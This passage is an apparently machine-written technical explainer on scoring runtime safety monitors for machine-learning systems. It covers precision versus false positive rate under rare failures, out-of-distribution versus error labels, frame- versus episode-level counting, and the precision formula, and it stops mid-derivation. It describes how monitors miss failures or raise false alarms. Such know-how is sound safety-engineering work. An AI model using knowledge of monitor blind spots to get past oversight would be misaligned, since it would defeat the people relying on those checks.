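# Measuring runtime safety monitors when failures are rare: precision, recall, true positive rate and false positive rate

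## What a runtime safety monitor decides and how its decisions are counted

A runtime safety monitor is a component that watches a system in operation and raises an alarm when it classifies the system as failing or outside the conditions its designers planned for. Engineers attach monitors to self-driving cars, drones, surgical robots and language models. Each monitor gives a yes-or-no answer for each input, output or run. Safety engineers have long built such components, under names like safety kernel and safety bag, and machine learning has created a new use for them.

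*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, explains why neural networks need runtime monitors. A neural network learns from examples, so nobody writes a full specification of what it should do. Testers cannot check every situation it will meet, and it can return a wrong answer with high confidence. Testing will therefore miss some errors, which the monitor has to catch while the system is running.

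A monitor can miss a failure or raise an alarm when there is no failure. The usual scores for monitors are calculated from counts of these errors and of correct decisions. They differ mainly in their denominators, and this difference matters a lot when failures are rare.

### From a signal to an alarm

Monitors attach to a model at different points, and some use only its input. A common design for these is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on normal images rebuilds them well, so a large rebuilding error suggests that a new image is abnormal. This kind of monitor needs no access to the model it protects, but it also does not account for which inputs that model handles badly.

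Other monitors compare the pattern of active neurons in the model's hidden layers with the patterns from training. Others examine the output, for instance by using the model's confidence or by checking whether a series of outputs makes sense. An object that keeps vanishing and reappearing in successive video frames suggests a detection error. A monitor can also use a separate sensor, such as a lidar (a laser that measures distance), whose readings should agree with the shapes the model finds in the camera image.

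Few of these designs produce a yes or no directly. They produce a number, and Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, note that most research on neural-network monitors concentrates on that number and has little to say about the decision. The standard baseline for an image classifier shows how one becomes the other. The classifier's last layer gives a raw value $f_i$ for each class, and the softmax function turns these values into positive shares that add up to 1:

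$$p_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j)}$$

The largest share is the model's confidence, and 1 minus the confidence is a score that rises with doubt. Say a three-class model returns the raw values 4, 1 and 0 for one image. The largest share is 0.94, so the score is 0.06. For a second image it returns 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, the largest share is 0.40 and the score is 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor stays silent on the first image and raises an alarm on the second. In symbols, for a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$:

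$$m(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (alarm)} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ 0 \text{ (silence)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Many published scores are instead high for inputs that look normal. The alarm then goes off when the score is below the threshold, and nothing else changes.

An input can get a low doubt score even when it is unlike anything the model was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to recognize only trucks and cars. The model may confidently label a dog "truck" if the features it learned for telling trucks from cars happen to match the dog. The doubt score is then close to zero, and the monitor raises no alarm. Li, Lu and colleagues also trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. A score that measures how far an image's internal features lie from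 those of the training images was barely better than chance at separating the dogs from the familiar images.

An alarm protects only by triggering a fallback, which is what the system does next. The most direct fallback is to switch to a simpler controller that does not use the suspect model, but this is hard to arrange when only a neural network can interpret the camera image. Complex vehicles therefore tend to brake or hand control to a human driver. A chatbot might refuse or pass the conversation to a person. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors do not examine the fallback. This is a gap because every fallback has some drawback, which is why a false alarm counts as an error.

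### Out-of-domain and out-of-distribution inputs

An out-of-domain input comes from outside the conditions for which engineers designed and tested the system. These conditions are called the operational design domain, a term that *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) traces to automotive safety. For a self-driving car, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, list road types, geography, speed ranges and weather among the features of this domain. If the domain covers ordinary rain but not floods, a flooded street is an out-of-domain input. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that Waymo suspended its San Francisco service in November 2026 after several of its cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused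 traffic jams.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a model trained to label every pixel of a street scene using Cityscapes, a public collection of urban driving images. If a dog crosses the road, any label the model gives those pixels is wrong because it has no class for dogs.

The dog is out-of-distribution but not out-of-domain, because any sensible design for a city car has to allow for dogs. Conversely, if the training set had included a few thousand photographs of floods, a flooded street would be in-distribution but still outside the conditions the car was meant for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) says that the model only approximates the design domain and does not cover parts of it adequately.

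Researchers often use out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which differ from the training data, as a stand-in for out-of-domain inputs, which fall outside the conditions the system was designed for. They do this because a program can compare an image with a training set, but can compare it with a design domain only if somebody has specified that domain. Engineers often use machine learning precisely because they cannot specify it. Neither kind of input necessarily causes a failure, and a model may also fail on an ordinary input.

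### The four cells

To count a monitor's decisions, we first choose which event is the "positive". For a safety monitor the natural choice is the failure, just as the disease is the positive in a medical test. Everything else counts as safe.

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, of which 100 are failures. Its monitor raises an alarm on 80% of the failures and on 2% of the safe decisions. It then catches 80 failures and misses 20. Of the 99,900 safe decisions, it raises false alarms on 1,998 and correctly raises no alarm on the other 97,902.

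| | Failure | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 (true positives) | 1,998 (false positives) | 2,078 |
| Silence | 20 (false negatives) | 97,902 (true negatives) | 97,922 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

All the basic rates come from these cells.

| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | alarms on failures ÷ all failures | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
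| Miss rate | silences on failures ÷ all failures | 20 / 100 = 0.20 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | alarms on safe decisions ÷ all safe decisions | 1,998 / 99,900 = 0.02 |
| Precision | alarms on failures ÷ all alarms | 80 / 2,078 = 0.038 |
| Base rate (π) | failures ÷ all decisions | 100 / 100,000 = 0.001 |
| Accuracy | correct alarms and correct silences ÷ all decisions | 97,982 / 100,000 = 0.980 |

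The miss rate is also called the false negative rate (FNR) and equals 1 minus the TPR. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of safe decisions that pass without an alarm. It equals 1 minus the FPR, or 0.98 here.

The TPR and the miss rate use only the failure column, and the FPR uses only the safe column. Precision uses the alarm row, which includes both columns, so it also depends on the base rate, the proportion of cases that are failures. The base rate depends on the system and its surroundings, and changing the monitor's threshold does not alter it.

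An FPR of 2% means that the monitor raises an alarm on 2% of safe decisions. This is easy to misread as 2% of alarms being false. The share of alarms that are false is 1 minus the precision. In the example it is 96% (1,998 of 2,078 alarms), because there are 999 safe decisions for every failure.

### Why accuracy is no use here

The monitor in the example has an accuracy of about 98%. A monitor that never raises an alarm would be wrong on the 100 failures and right on everything else, so its accuracy would be 99.9%. Accuracy therefore ranks a monitor that catches no failures above one that catches four in five.

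Both monitors correctly classify the 97,902 safe decisions that neither flags. The working monitor also catches 80 failures that the silent one misses, but it wrongly flags 1,998 safe decisions that the silent one classifies correctly. The silent monitor's accuracy is therefore higher by (1,998 − 80) / 100,000, or about 1.9 percentage points.

The same subtraction shows that a monitor is more accurate than one that never raises an alarm only if its true alarms outnumber its false ones. To meet that condition with 80 failures caught, the monitor could raise at most 79 false alarms in 99,900 safe decisions, an FPR below 0.08%. Ferreira and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead on unbalanced data, and the warning applies strongly when only one decision in a thousand is a failure. Accuracy also counts a missed failure and a false alarm equally, as one wrong decision each, though few people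 who run safety-critical systems would consider them equally bad.

### When the labels are the other way round

These definitions differ from those in much of the research on OOD detection, which treats familiar inputs as the positive class. A "true positive" is then a familiar input that the detector correctly accepts, and a "false positive" is an unfamiliar input that it wrongly accepts.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) used the labels this way in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which introduced a detector named ODIN. Their positives were images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, on which they had trained the classifier. Their negatives were images from Tiny ImageNet. They reported that ODIN cut the "FPR at 95% TPR" from 34.7% to 4.3%.

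The 95% in the published figure means that the detector passes 95% of familiar inputs and raises an alarm on the other 5%. With failures (here, unfamiliar inputs) as the positive class, that is an FPR of 5%. The published "FPR" is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector passes, which is the miss rate. ODIN's 4.3% is therefore its miss rate at an FPR of 5%.

A later paper confirms the translation. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) made the unfamiliar input the positive class and reran ODIN on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They reported a false negative rate of 4.30% at an FPR of 5%. With the same threshold, ODIN missed 50.92% of the images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, so the false negative rate depends on the choice of unfamiliar images.

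Misreading the label "FPR at 95% TPR" does more harm when the numbers are larger. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) identifies 655 validation images in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, that belong to none of those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but was originally labelled "electric ray". With EVA02-L, the most accurate ImageNet-trained classifier tested, the best of 21 detectors had an FPR at 95% TPR of 65.0% on these images. On NINCO, an earlier set also checked by hand, the figure was 16.9%.

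In the terms defined above, the detector has a TPR of 35.0% and a miss rate of 65.0% on the unfamiliar images, at an FPR of 5%. If 100 of 100,000 inputs were unfamiliar images and the rest were familiar, it would catch 35, miss 65 and raise 4,995 false alarms. A reader who assumed that the unfamiliar images were the positives would expect 95 catches and 64,935 false alarms, greatly overestimating both.

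The field has not settled on which class counts as positive either. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a widely used benchmark, took familiar images as positive, but its next version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), took unfamiliar ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers using each convention and some that never state their choice. Papers from 2026 still differ. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* defines the metric as the share of unfamiliar inputs let through, while *What Information Matters?* defines it as the share of familiar inputs flagged.

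*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, mixes the two. It defines unfamiliar images as the positive class, then measures the FPR at the point where 95% of familiar images are correctly classified. Taken literally, the FPR would be the share of familiar images wrongly flagged, which would be 5% for every detector. The paper presumably means the share of unfamiliar images that the detector lets through.

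Other papers avoid the problem by stating that they fix the rate on familiar inputs. For example, *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) treats unfamiliar inputs as positive and reports the TPR at an FPR of 5%. The most common versions translate as follows.

| Published metric | Positive class in the source | Meaning with failures as positive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR at 95% TPR | Familiar inputs | Miss rate at an FPR of 5% | Liang and colleagues |
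| FPR at 95% TPR | Unfamiliar inputs | FPR at a TPR of 95% | *What Information Matters?* |
| FNR at 95% TNR | Unsafe predictions | Miss rate at an FPR of 5% | Dang and colleagues |
| TPR at 95% TNR | Invalid inputs | TPR at an FPR of 5% | Ferreira and colleagues |
| TPR at 5% FPR | Unfamiliar inputs | TPR at an FPR of 5% | *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* |

When a paper doesn't state its positive class, readers can infer it from which inputs the 95% refers to. If 95% of the familiar inputs pass, the reported "FPR" is a miss rate.

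## Choosing which events count as failures and over what unit

After making failures the positive class, an evaluator still has to define a failure. The evaluator can count unfamiliar inputs, wrong outputs or hazardous situations as failures, and each choice gives different rates for the same monitor and recordings. The evaluator also has to decide whether one case is a camera frame, a whole run or an hour of operation. That decision alone can change the false positive rate from 0.1% to 20%.

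### Unfamiliar, wrong or hazardous

The three targets often coincide, but it is easy to think of cases that separate them.

| Case | Unfamiliar input | Wrong output | Hazardous situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with no class for dogs labels a dog ahead of the car "road" | yes | yes | yes |
| The model misses a pedestrian ahead in ordinary daylight | no | yes | yes |
| The model labels a parked van "truck" and the car steers around it | no | yes | no |
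| The model recognizes a stop sign in snow, though no training image had snow | yes | no | no |
| The model detects a pedestrian, but the car is going too fast to stop | no | no | yes |

Raising no alarm about the van is a miss if wrong outputs count as failures, but a true negative if only hazards do.

Hazard is closest to what safety engineers care about, but somebody has to define it. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, do so with a formula over the system's states. One of their examples is the cartpole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. For 20 time steps, the pole's angle θ must stay under 12 degrees and the cart's position x must stay within 2.4 units of the center. The margin of safety is

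$$\rho = \min_{20\ \text{steps}} \min\left(12 - |\theta|,\ 2.4 - |x|\right)$$

A positive ρ means that the requirement holds. If the pole leans by at most 9 degrees and the cart strays by at most 1.4 units, the two margins are 3 and 1, so ρ is 1. (The formula compares degrees with units of distance, which is a bit arbitrary, but the sign comes out right.)

Lin and colleagues trained a small neural network to control the cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. On average, the network kept the pole up when the mass changed, but it did worse with stronger gravity and with some pole lengths. In many settings, the cart's movements were very unlikely under the training data, yet ρ stayed high. An OOD detector would have raised alarms in those settings even though the pole was not close to falling.

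Lin and colleagues' own monitor predicts the system's next few states and raises an alarm when the predicted margin is too small, so it needs no definition of "unfamiliar". However, they assume that the monitor has error-free information about the map, the obstacles and the system's own state. That assumption can't be made for a camera system's monitor, because its purpose is to catch perception errors. Evaluators with a simulator can count accidents as failures, but for perception they usually choose between counting unfamiliar inputs and counting wrong outputs.

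### What a perfect out-of-distribution detector misses

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define both targets formally. Let $f$ be the model, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of possible inputs and $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer for input $x$. The model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is right:

$$D_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

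Out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection is the task of raising an alarm on everything outside this set. The perfect OMS monitor is

$$m_f^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in D_f \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For OOD detection, let $D_{\text{ID}}$ be the set of all inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data. The perfect OOD monitor is

$$m^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in D_{\text{ID}} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

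The OOD definition does not include the model $f$, so two networks trained on the same images have the same perfect OOD monitor, even if one makes twice as many errors.

The two monitors differ on unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly. The perfect OOD monitor raises an alarm on these inputs. If errors are the target, these alarms are false, and they make the system less available without making it safer. The monitors also differ on familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. The perfect OOD monitor raises no alarm on these, so the errors go undetected.

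Guérin and colleagues ran an experiment to see how much this matters in practice. As familiar data they used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and the house numbers of SVHN. They paired each collection with nine OOD sets, 27 in total:

- three sets of images from classes that the model lacks, which they call novelty;
- three altered versions of the familiar test images (brighter, blurred or pixelated);
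- three sets of adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that an attacker computes to make the model fail.

They repeated everything with two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, which gave 54 scenarios.

A perfect OOD detector, simulated using the known labels, raised an alarm on every OOD image and on no familiar image. When it was scored on the network's errors, its median recall across the 18 novelty scenarios was below 0.93, so in at least half of them it missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was worse for altered images and for attacks. Precision was 1 for novelty, because the network can't correctly classify an image from a class it lacks, but it was considerably lower for the other two.

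I expect the 7% to be much higher in most real systems, because it depends on the proportion of OOD images in the test. Suppose a classifier is right on 93.7% of familiar images and receives 10,000 inputs. If half of them belong to new classes, it makes 315 errors on the familiar half and 5,000 on the rest. A perfect OOD detector catches 5,000 of those 5,315 errors, or 94%. If only 1% belong to new classes, the classifier makes 624 errors on familiar inputs and 100 on new ones, and the same detector catches 100 of the 724 errors, or 14%.

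Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. Two, Mahalanobis and Outside-the-Box, use the network's internal features. The other four use its outputs, either the softmax confidence or a related "energy" score, each with and without ReAct, a technique that clips unusually high activations. For each pair of monitors, the researchers tested statistically whether one was consistently better across the 54 scenarios.

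The ranking of the monitors changed depending on whether the target was errors or OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and raises an alarm on anything outside them, clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for OOD inputs. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see with errors as the target. The comparison used the threshold with the best F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for each monitor that needs one, so it shows these monitors at their best. Even so, an engineer who chose a monitor from the OOD results could easily choose the wrong one for catching errors.

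One likely reason for such reversals is that some familiar images are ambiguous. Li, Lu and colleagues found that classifiers are less certain about ordinary ImageNet photographs that show several objects, and that uncertainty scores separate these poorly from OOD images. An alarm on such a photograph counts as false on an OOD benchmark, but it may well be correct if the monitor is meant to detect classification errors, since the model has several plausible labels to choose from.

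The target also affects how engineers should build a monitor. Many monitors learn what is normal from the model's training images, a few of which the model misclassifies. The ResNet in the experiment misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When Guérin and colleagues left misclassified images out while fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, its average recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77 and its precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain was small but consistent across scenarios, and leaving these images out takes almost no extra effort.

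*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) also argues for scoring OOD detectors and error detectors on the same task, with failures from many sources. According to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), most metrics still treat OOD inputs separately from errors on familiar inputs.

### "Unfamiliar" has no sharp edge

An evaluator who uses out-of-distribution (OOD) labels still has to decide how unfamiliar an input must be to count as OOD. Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by brightening the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, where a factor of 1 is the original image.

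| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Correct answers per 1,000 images | Errors per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.937 | 937 | 63 |
| 2 | 0.804 | 804 | 196 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 552 | 448 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 379 | 621 |

Accuracy falls steadily, and nothing in the table marks the point where the images become OOD. If the evaluator sets that point at 2, a perfect OOD detector discards 804 correct answers to prevent 196 errors. At 4, it discards 379 to prevent 621.

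The experiment with 27 OOD sets used a brightness factor of 3. When the 10,000 brightened test images are combined with the 10,000 originals, the network makes 4,480 errors on the brightened images and 630 on the originals. A perfect OOD detector, which flags every brightened image and no originals, catches 88% of the errors, but 55% of its alarms are on images the network classifies correctly.

The boundary is clearer for new classes, since a dinosaur is not one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Guérin and colleagues also consider calling a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a fixed level. That definition is unambiguous once someone picks the level, but it applies to sets, and a runtime monitor has to judge one image at a time.

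Some of the disagreement is about which inputs a model should handle. Researchers distinguish semantic shift, where the input belongs to a new class, from covariate shift, where the class is familiar but the lighting, weather or sensor has changed. According to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), some researchers hold that models should handle all covariate shift and that detectors should flag only new classes. The paper argues against this view because some artifacts make an image useless for the task, in which case the prediction should be discarded.

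Li, Lu and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake of rejecting inputs that a model should handle. A hospital would usually prefer a model that works on another hospital's scans to one that rejects them. Training for rejection can also make a model less accurate. When they trained a network to be uncertain on a collection of odd images, its accuracy under covariate shift fell by over 10%.

Scoring the monitor on the model's errors removes the need to settle this. An alarm on a scan from the other hospital is correct if the model gets that scan wrong, and false otherwise.

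### The case for OOD labels

There are still good reasons to label by unfamiliarity. To score a monitor on errors, evaluators need examples of errors, and they can collect only the kinds they have thought of or come across. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) points out that making a robot fail on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that the range of possible failures is too wide to collect examples of them all. Evaluators can assign OOD labels without a list of failures, in the hope that a failure nobody foresaw will look unusual.

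Another argument is that a model may classify a very bright image correctly by chance, in conditions where nobody has tested it. This may be part of why regulators are interested in OOD monitoring. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* names the European Union Aviation Safety Agency among the authorities that stress the need for it.

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, provide some of the best evidence on unforeseen failures, though it is mixed. They had AI agents write programs that play games and manage software, along with checks on the programs' assumptions. They then changed the environment and counted a program as failing if its average score over ten episodes fell below half its normal level.

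The agents' own checks, which are like a list of anticipated problems, missed 52% of the failures in the game Seaquest, 55% in the game Kangaroo and 64% in a task of adding and removing servers. A "general monitor" learned the normal ranges of recorded variables from 20 ordinary runs and raised an alarm when a run left them. It used no information about how the programs might fail, and it missed only 5%, 18% and 0% of the failures respectively.

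But it responded to change whether or not the program failed. In these three domains, it raised alarms in 52% to 69% of the cases where the program kept working after the change. On unchanged episodes it raised alarms at most 3% of the time, so an evaluator who tested only on those would have thought its FPR was excellent.

A simple rule that raised an alarm when the program's success count halved missed 7% to 9% of the failures and raised alarms on at most 11% of the working cases. Its success is unsurprising because the rule is close to the definition of failure, and it works only where the program can observe the outcome. In AppWorld, where programs compile reports and cannot check whether the reports are correct, the general monitor missed 61% of the failures. The changes there affected formats and identities that the monitor did not record. An unforeseen failure may look normal in the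 variables that a monitor uses.

Robot studies also find that many unfamiliar inputs are harmless. *VLA-Scope* (2026) tested a robot controller under several kinds of change, with 200 episodes of each. The controller failed in 27.5% of episodes when the layout changed and in 77.5% when the camera changed. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would have raised an alarm on all 200 layout episodes, including the 145 that succeeded. Römer and colleagues found that one detector of unusual observations flagged 76% of successful episodes.

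Results on completely new tasks are less clear. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured monitors by AUROC, the chance that a random failure gets a higher score than a random success (0.5 is guessing). In simulation, three monitors that look for novelty scored 0.87 to 0.90 per episode. They scored only 0.63 to 0.67 on tasks left out of their training, presumably because successful episodes of a new task also look new. On a real robot, the same three did no worse on new tasks, but they were weak to begin with, at 0.54 to 0.69 when scored step by step.

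Bhardwaj and colleagues' own monitor uses the controller's internal activations to estimate how far the task has progressed, and raises an alarm when progress falls behind schedule. In simulation, its score hardly changed on new tasks (0.909 to 0.900). It learned only from successful episodes, so a monitor can be designed to detect failures without training on examples of them.

I think this answers most of the case for OOD labels, because the strongest argument for them applies to building monitors and not to scoring them. Guérin and colleagues stress that OOD and OMS are evaluation settings and that the same monitors can be used in both. Engineers can fit a monitor on normal data alone, then score it on every error the model makes in testing. OOD sets are still valuable as a source of strange inputs. The evaluator runs the model on them and counts only the inputs it gets wrong as failures.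 Researchers who test language-model monitors on types of failure left out of training have a similar aim.

No test set covers every kind of unusual input. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier with an extra class for "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of that class. The extra class worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice. A monitor that does well on one set of unusual inputs may likewise do badly on another.

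Scoring on errors has one clear exception. If the rules forbid operation outside the design domain, leaving the domain is itself the failure, so an alarm at a flooded street is correct even if the car would have made it through.

### From frames to episodes and hours

An FPR also needs a unit. Suppose a monitor checks every camera frame and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of safe frames. For one frame, the chance of silence is 1 − FPR. If the frames are independent, the chance of silence on all $n$ frames of a safe episode is that number multiplied by itself $n$ times. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

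$$\text{FPR}_{\text{episode}} = 1 - (1 - \text{FPR}_{\text{frame}})^n$$

If a monitor has a 0.1% false positive rate per frame and errors are independent across frames, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 220-frame episode is 1 − 0.999²²⁰, or about 20%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the monitor would need a per-frame false positive rate of about 0.005%, or one false alarm in 22,000 frames.

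At 10 frames a second, a monitor with an FPR of 0.1% checks 36,000 frames an hour and raises 36 false alarms an hour on average. If each false alarm made the car brake, it would brake for no reason every 100 seconds on average, which few drivers would put up with.

Frames are not independent, because each looks much like the one before it. Suppose the monitor makes the same decision for all ten frames in a block. The episode then amounts to 22 independent decisions, and the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.999²², or 2.2%. If all frames of an episode always get the same decision, the chance is 0.1%. The actual rate could be anywhere in this range and can only be found by measuring it on whole episodes.

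When frames are correlated, the monitor still flags an average of 36 safe frames an hour, because averages add up whether or not the frames are independent. But the flagged frames now come in bursts. If each burst is ten frames long, the driver gets 3.6 bursts an hour on average and would probably experience each one as a single alarm.

Robotics researchers often define the false positive rate (FPR) over the whole episode. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), the FPR is the probability of a false alarm at any point in a successful episode. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) also limits the rate per episode. A simple way to do this is to record the highest score in each of a set of successful episodes, then set the threshold so that only a chosen share of these maxima exceed it. With 50 episodes and a target of 10%, the threshold is roughly the fifth-highest maximum.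 This method assumes that new episodes resemble the ones used to set the threshold, but it does not require frames to be independent.

Römer and colleagues compared both kinds of threshold in their monitor, FIPER, which raises an alarm only when its scores for unusual observations and uncertain actions are both high. When the thresholds were set for each step, so that 1% to 10% of successful episodes exceeded them at that step, FIPER flagged 35% of successful episodes. When they were set for the whole episode, it flagged 13% or 16%. These figures are still above the target, possibly because the tests included altered objects that the guarantee does not cover. The whole-episode thresholds also lowered recall from 0.91 to 0.59 or 0.72.

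Letting either of two detectors raise the alarm can also increase the risk of false alarms (*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, 2026). If each detector has an episode FPR of 5%, the pair can have an episode FPR of up to 10%.

Requiring repeated alarms instead lowers the false positive rate. Cao and colleagues counted an episode as flagged if any step raised an alarm, but counted a failure as caught only if the detector flagged at least five of ten episodes. If a detector wrongly flags each episode with a 20% chance, independently of the others, it reaches five out of ten only about 3% of the time. This rule delays detection by several episodes, which is acceptable for a program that compiles reports but too slow for a car.

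### Longer episodes give more chances to raise an alarm

Recall also grows with the number of frames, which can make a worthless monitor look useful. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that on one set of simulated robot tasks, successful episodes had a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones 28, because an episode stops when the robot succeeds but otherwise continues until time runs out. A monitor that raises an alarm at random on 5% of steps would flag 49% of 13-step episodes and 76% of 28-step episodes, so its recall would be well above its FPR even though it uses no information about the robot.

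A monitor that only counts steps can do far better than this. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a "clock" that ignores the robot and raises an alarm after a set number of steps. On PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the clock had a balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the TNR) of 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER.

A follow-up experiment to confirm the cause used 816 new episodes with a different controller and varied only the stopping rule. The clock scored 0.500, which is chance, when every episode ran for the same length, and 0.965 when episodes stopped at success.

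Elapsed time is evidence of failure, since a robot that has taken twice as long as usual is probably in trouble. But alarms based on elapsed time tend to come late, and they were never significantly better than FIPER on a metric that gives less credit for late alarms.

A fairer test compares only episodes that are still running at the same step. A quarter of the way through the maximum length, FIPER's balanced accuracy on PushT was 0.533, barely above chance. On two other tasks, sorting and stacking blocks, it was 0.547 and 0.601, down from 0.661 and 0.732 over full episodes. However, the successes still running at a late step are the slow ones, and there may be few of them. In *VLA-Scope*, only seven successes were left at step 200. At a minimum, a study that scores whole episodes should report when episodes stop and how long the successes and failures last.

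The unit can also change which monitor ranks higher. Bhardwaj and colleagues marked by hand the moment each failed episode went wrong and counted every later step as a failure. Their progress monitor ranked fourth of twelve when they scored whole episodes and eighth when they scored single steps. Early warnings may explain part of the difference, because an alarm shortly before the marked moment counts as false when scoring steps but as correct when scoring episodes.

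### The base rate changes with the unit

Suppose a robot runs 1,000 episodes of 220 frames each, at 10 frames a second. Ten episodes contain a failure, and each failure lasts 20 frames. The monitor again has an FPR of 0.1% per frame, and the frames are independent.

| Unit | Base rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 200 of 220,000, or 0.09% | 0.1% |
| Episode | 10 of 1,000, or 1% | 20% |
| Hour | about 80% of hours contain a failure | almost 100% |

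Every row describes the same robot and monitor. Nearly every hour contains a false alarm, so the hourly row is useless as a yes-or-no score. A count of 36 false alarms an hour is much more informative.

The best unit depends on the fallback. If an alarm makes the system discard one frame and use the next, frames are a sensible unit. If it stops the robot, the episode is a better unit. If it calls a human operator, the operator will want to know the number of alarms per hour.

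The base rate and the FPR must use the same unit. Suppose the monitor catches eight of the ten failed episodes. Applying the frame FPR of 0.1% to the 990 safe episodes gives about one false alarm, which wrongly suggests that eight of every nine alarms are real. The episode FPR of 20% gives about 196 false alarms, so only 4% of alarms are real.

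## Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

In two of the examples so far, the monitors caught 80% of the failures and had a precision of about 4%, although one had an FPR of 2% and the other had an FPR of 20%. Their precision was similar because failures were rarer in the example with the 2% FPR, where they made up 0.1% of the 100,000 decisions, compared with 1% of the 1,000 robot episodes in the other example.

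### The formula for precision

Suppose a monitor checks $N$ cases and the base rate is $\pi$. There are $\pi N$ failures, and the monitor raises an alarm on a share TPR of them, which gives $\text{TPR} \cdot \pi N$ real alarms. The other $(1-\pi)N$ cases are safe and produce $\text{FPR} \cdot (1-\pi)N$ false alarms. Precision is the number of real alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and $N$ cancels:

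$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi}{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \pi)}$$

For the 100,000 decisions, the formula gives a precision of 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.01998), or 3.8%. It is a case of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, which here is the alarm.

It is easier to see what drives the result in terms of odds. Dividing the real alarms by the false ones gives

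$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1 - \text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

The left side is the odds that an alarm is real. The first factor on the right is the odds of failure before taking the alarm into account. The second is how many times more likely an alarm is on a failure than on a safe case.

For the 100,000 decisions, the prior odds are 1 to 999 and TPR/FPR is 40, so the odds after an alarm are 40 to 999, or about 1 to 25. For the robot episodes, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and TPR/FPR is 4, so the odds after an alarm are 4 to 99, which is also about 1 to 25.

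Doubling the TPR would improve the odds as much as halving the FPR. But a TPR of 80% can't double, because it can't go above 100%, while the FPR can keep falling. The table shows the effect on the monitor that checks 100,000 decisions.

| Change | TPR | FPR | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 2% | 80 | 1,998 | 3.8% |
| Catch every failure | 100% | 2% | 100 | 1,998 | 4.8% |
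| Halve the FPR | 80% | 1% | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| Cut the FPR to a tenth | 80% | 0.2% | 80 | 200 | 29% |

Catching the last 20 failures may be well worth doing, but it barely changes how likely an alarm is to be correct.

An engineer can also start from a target precision $p$ and solve for the FPR:

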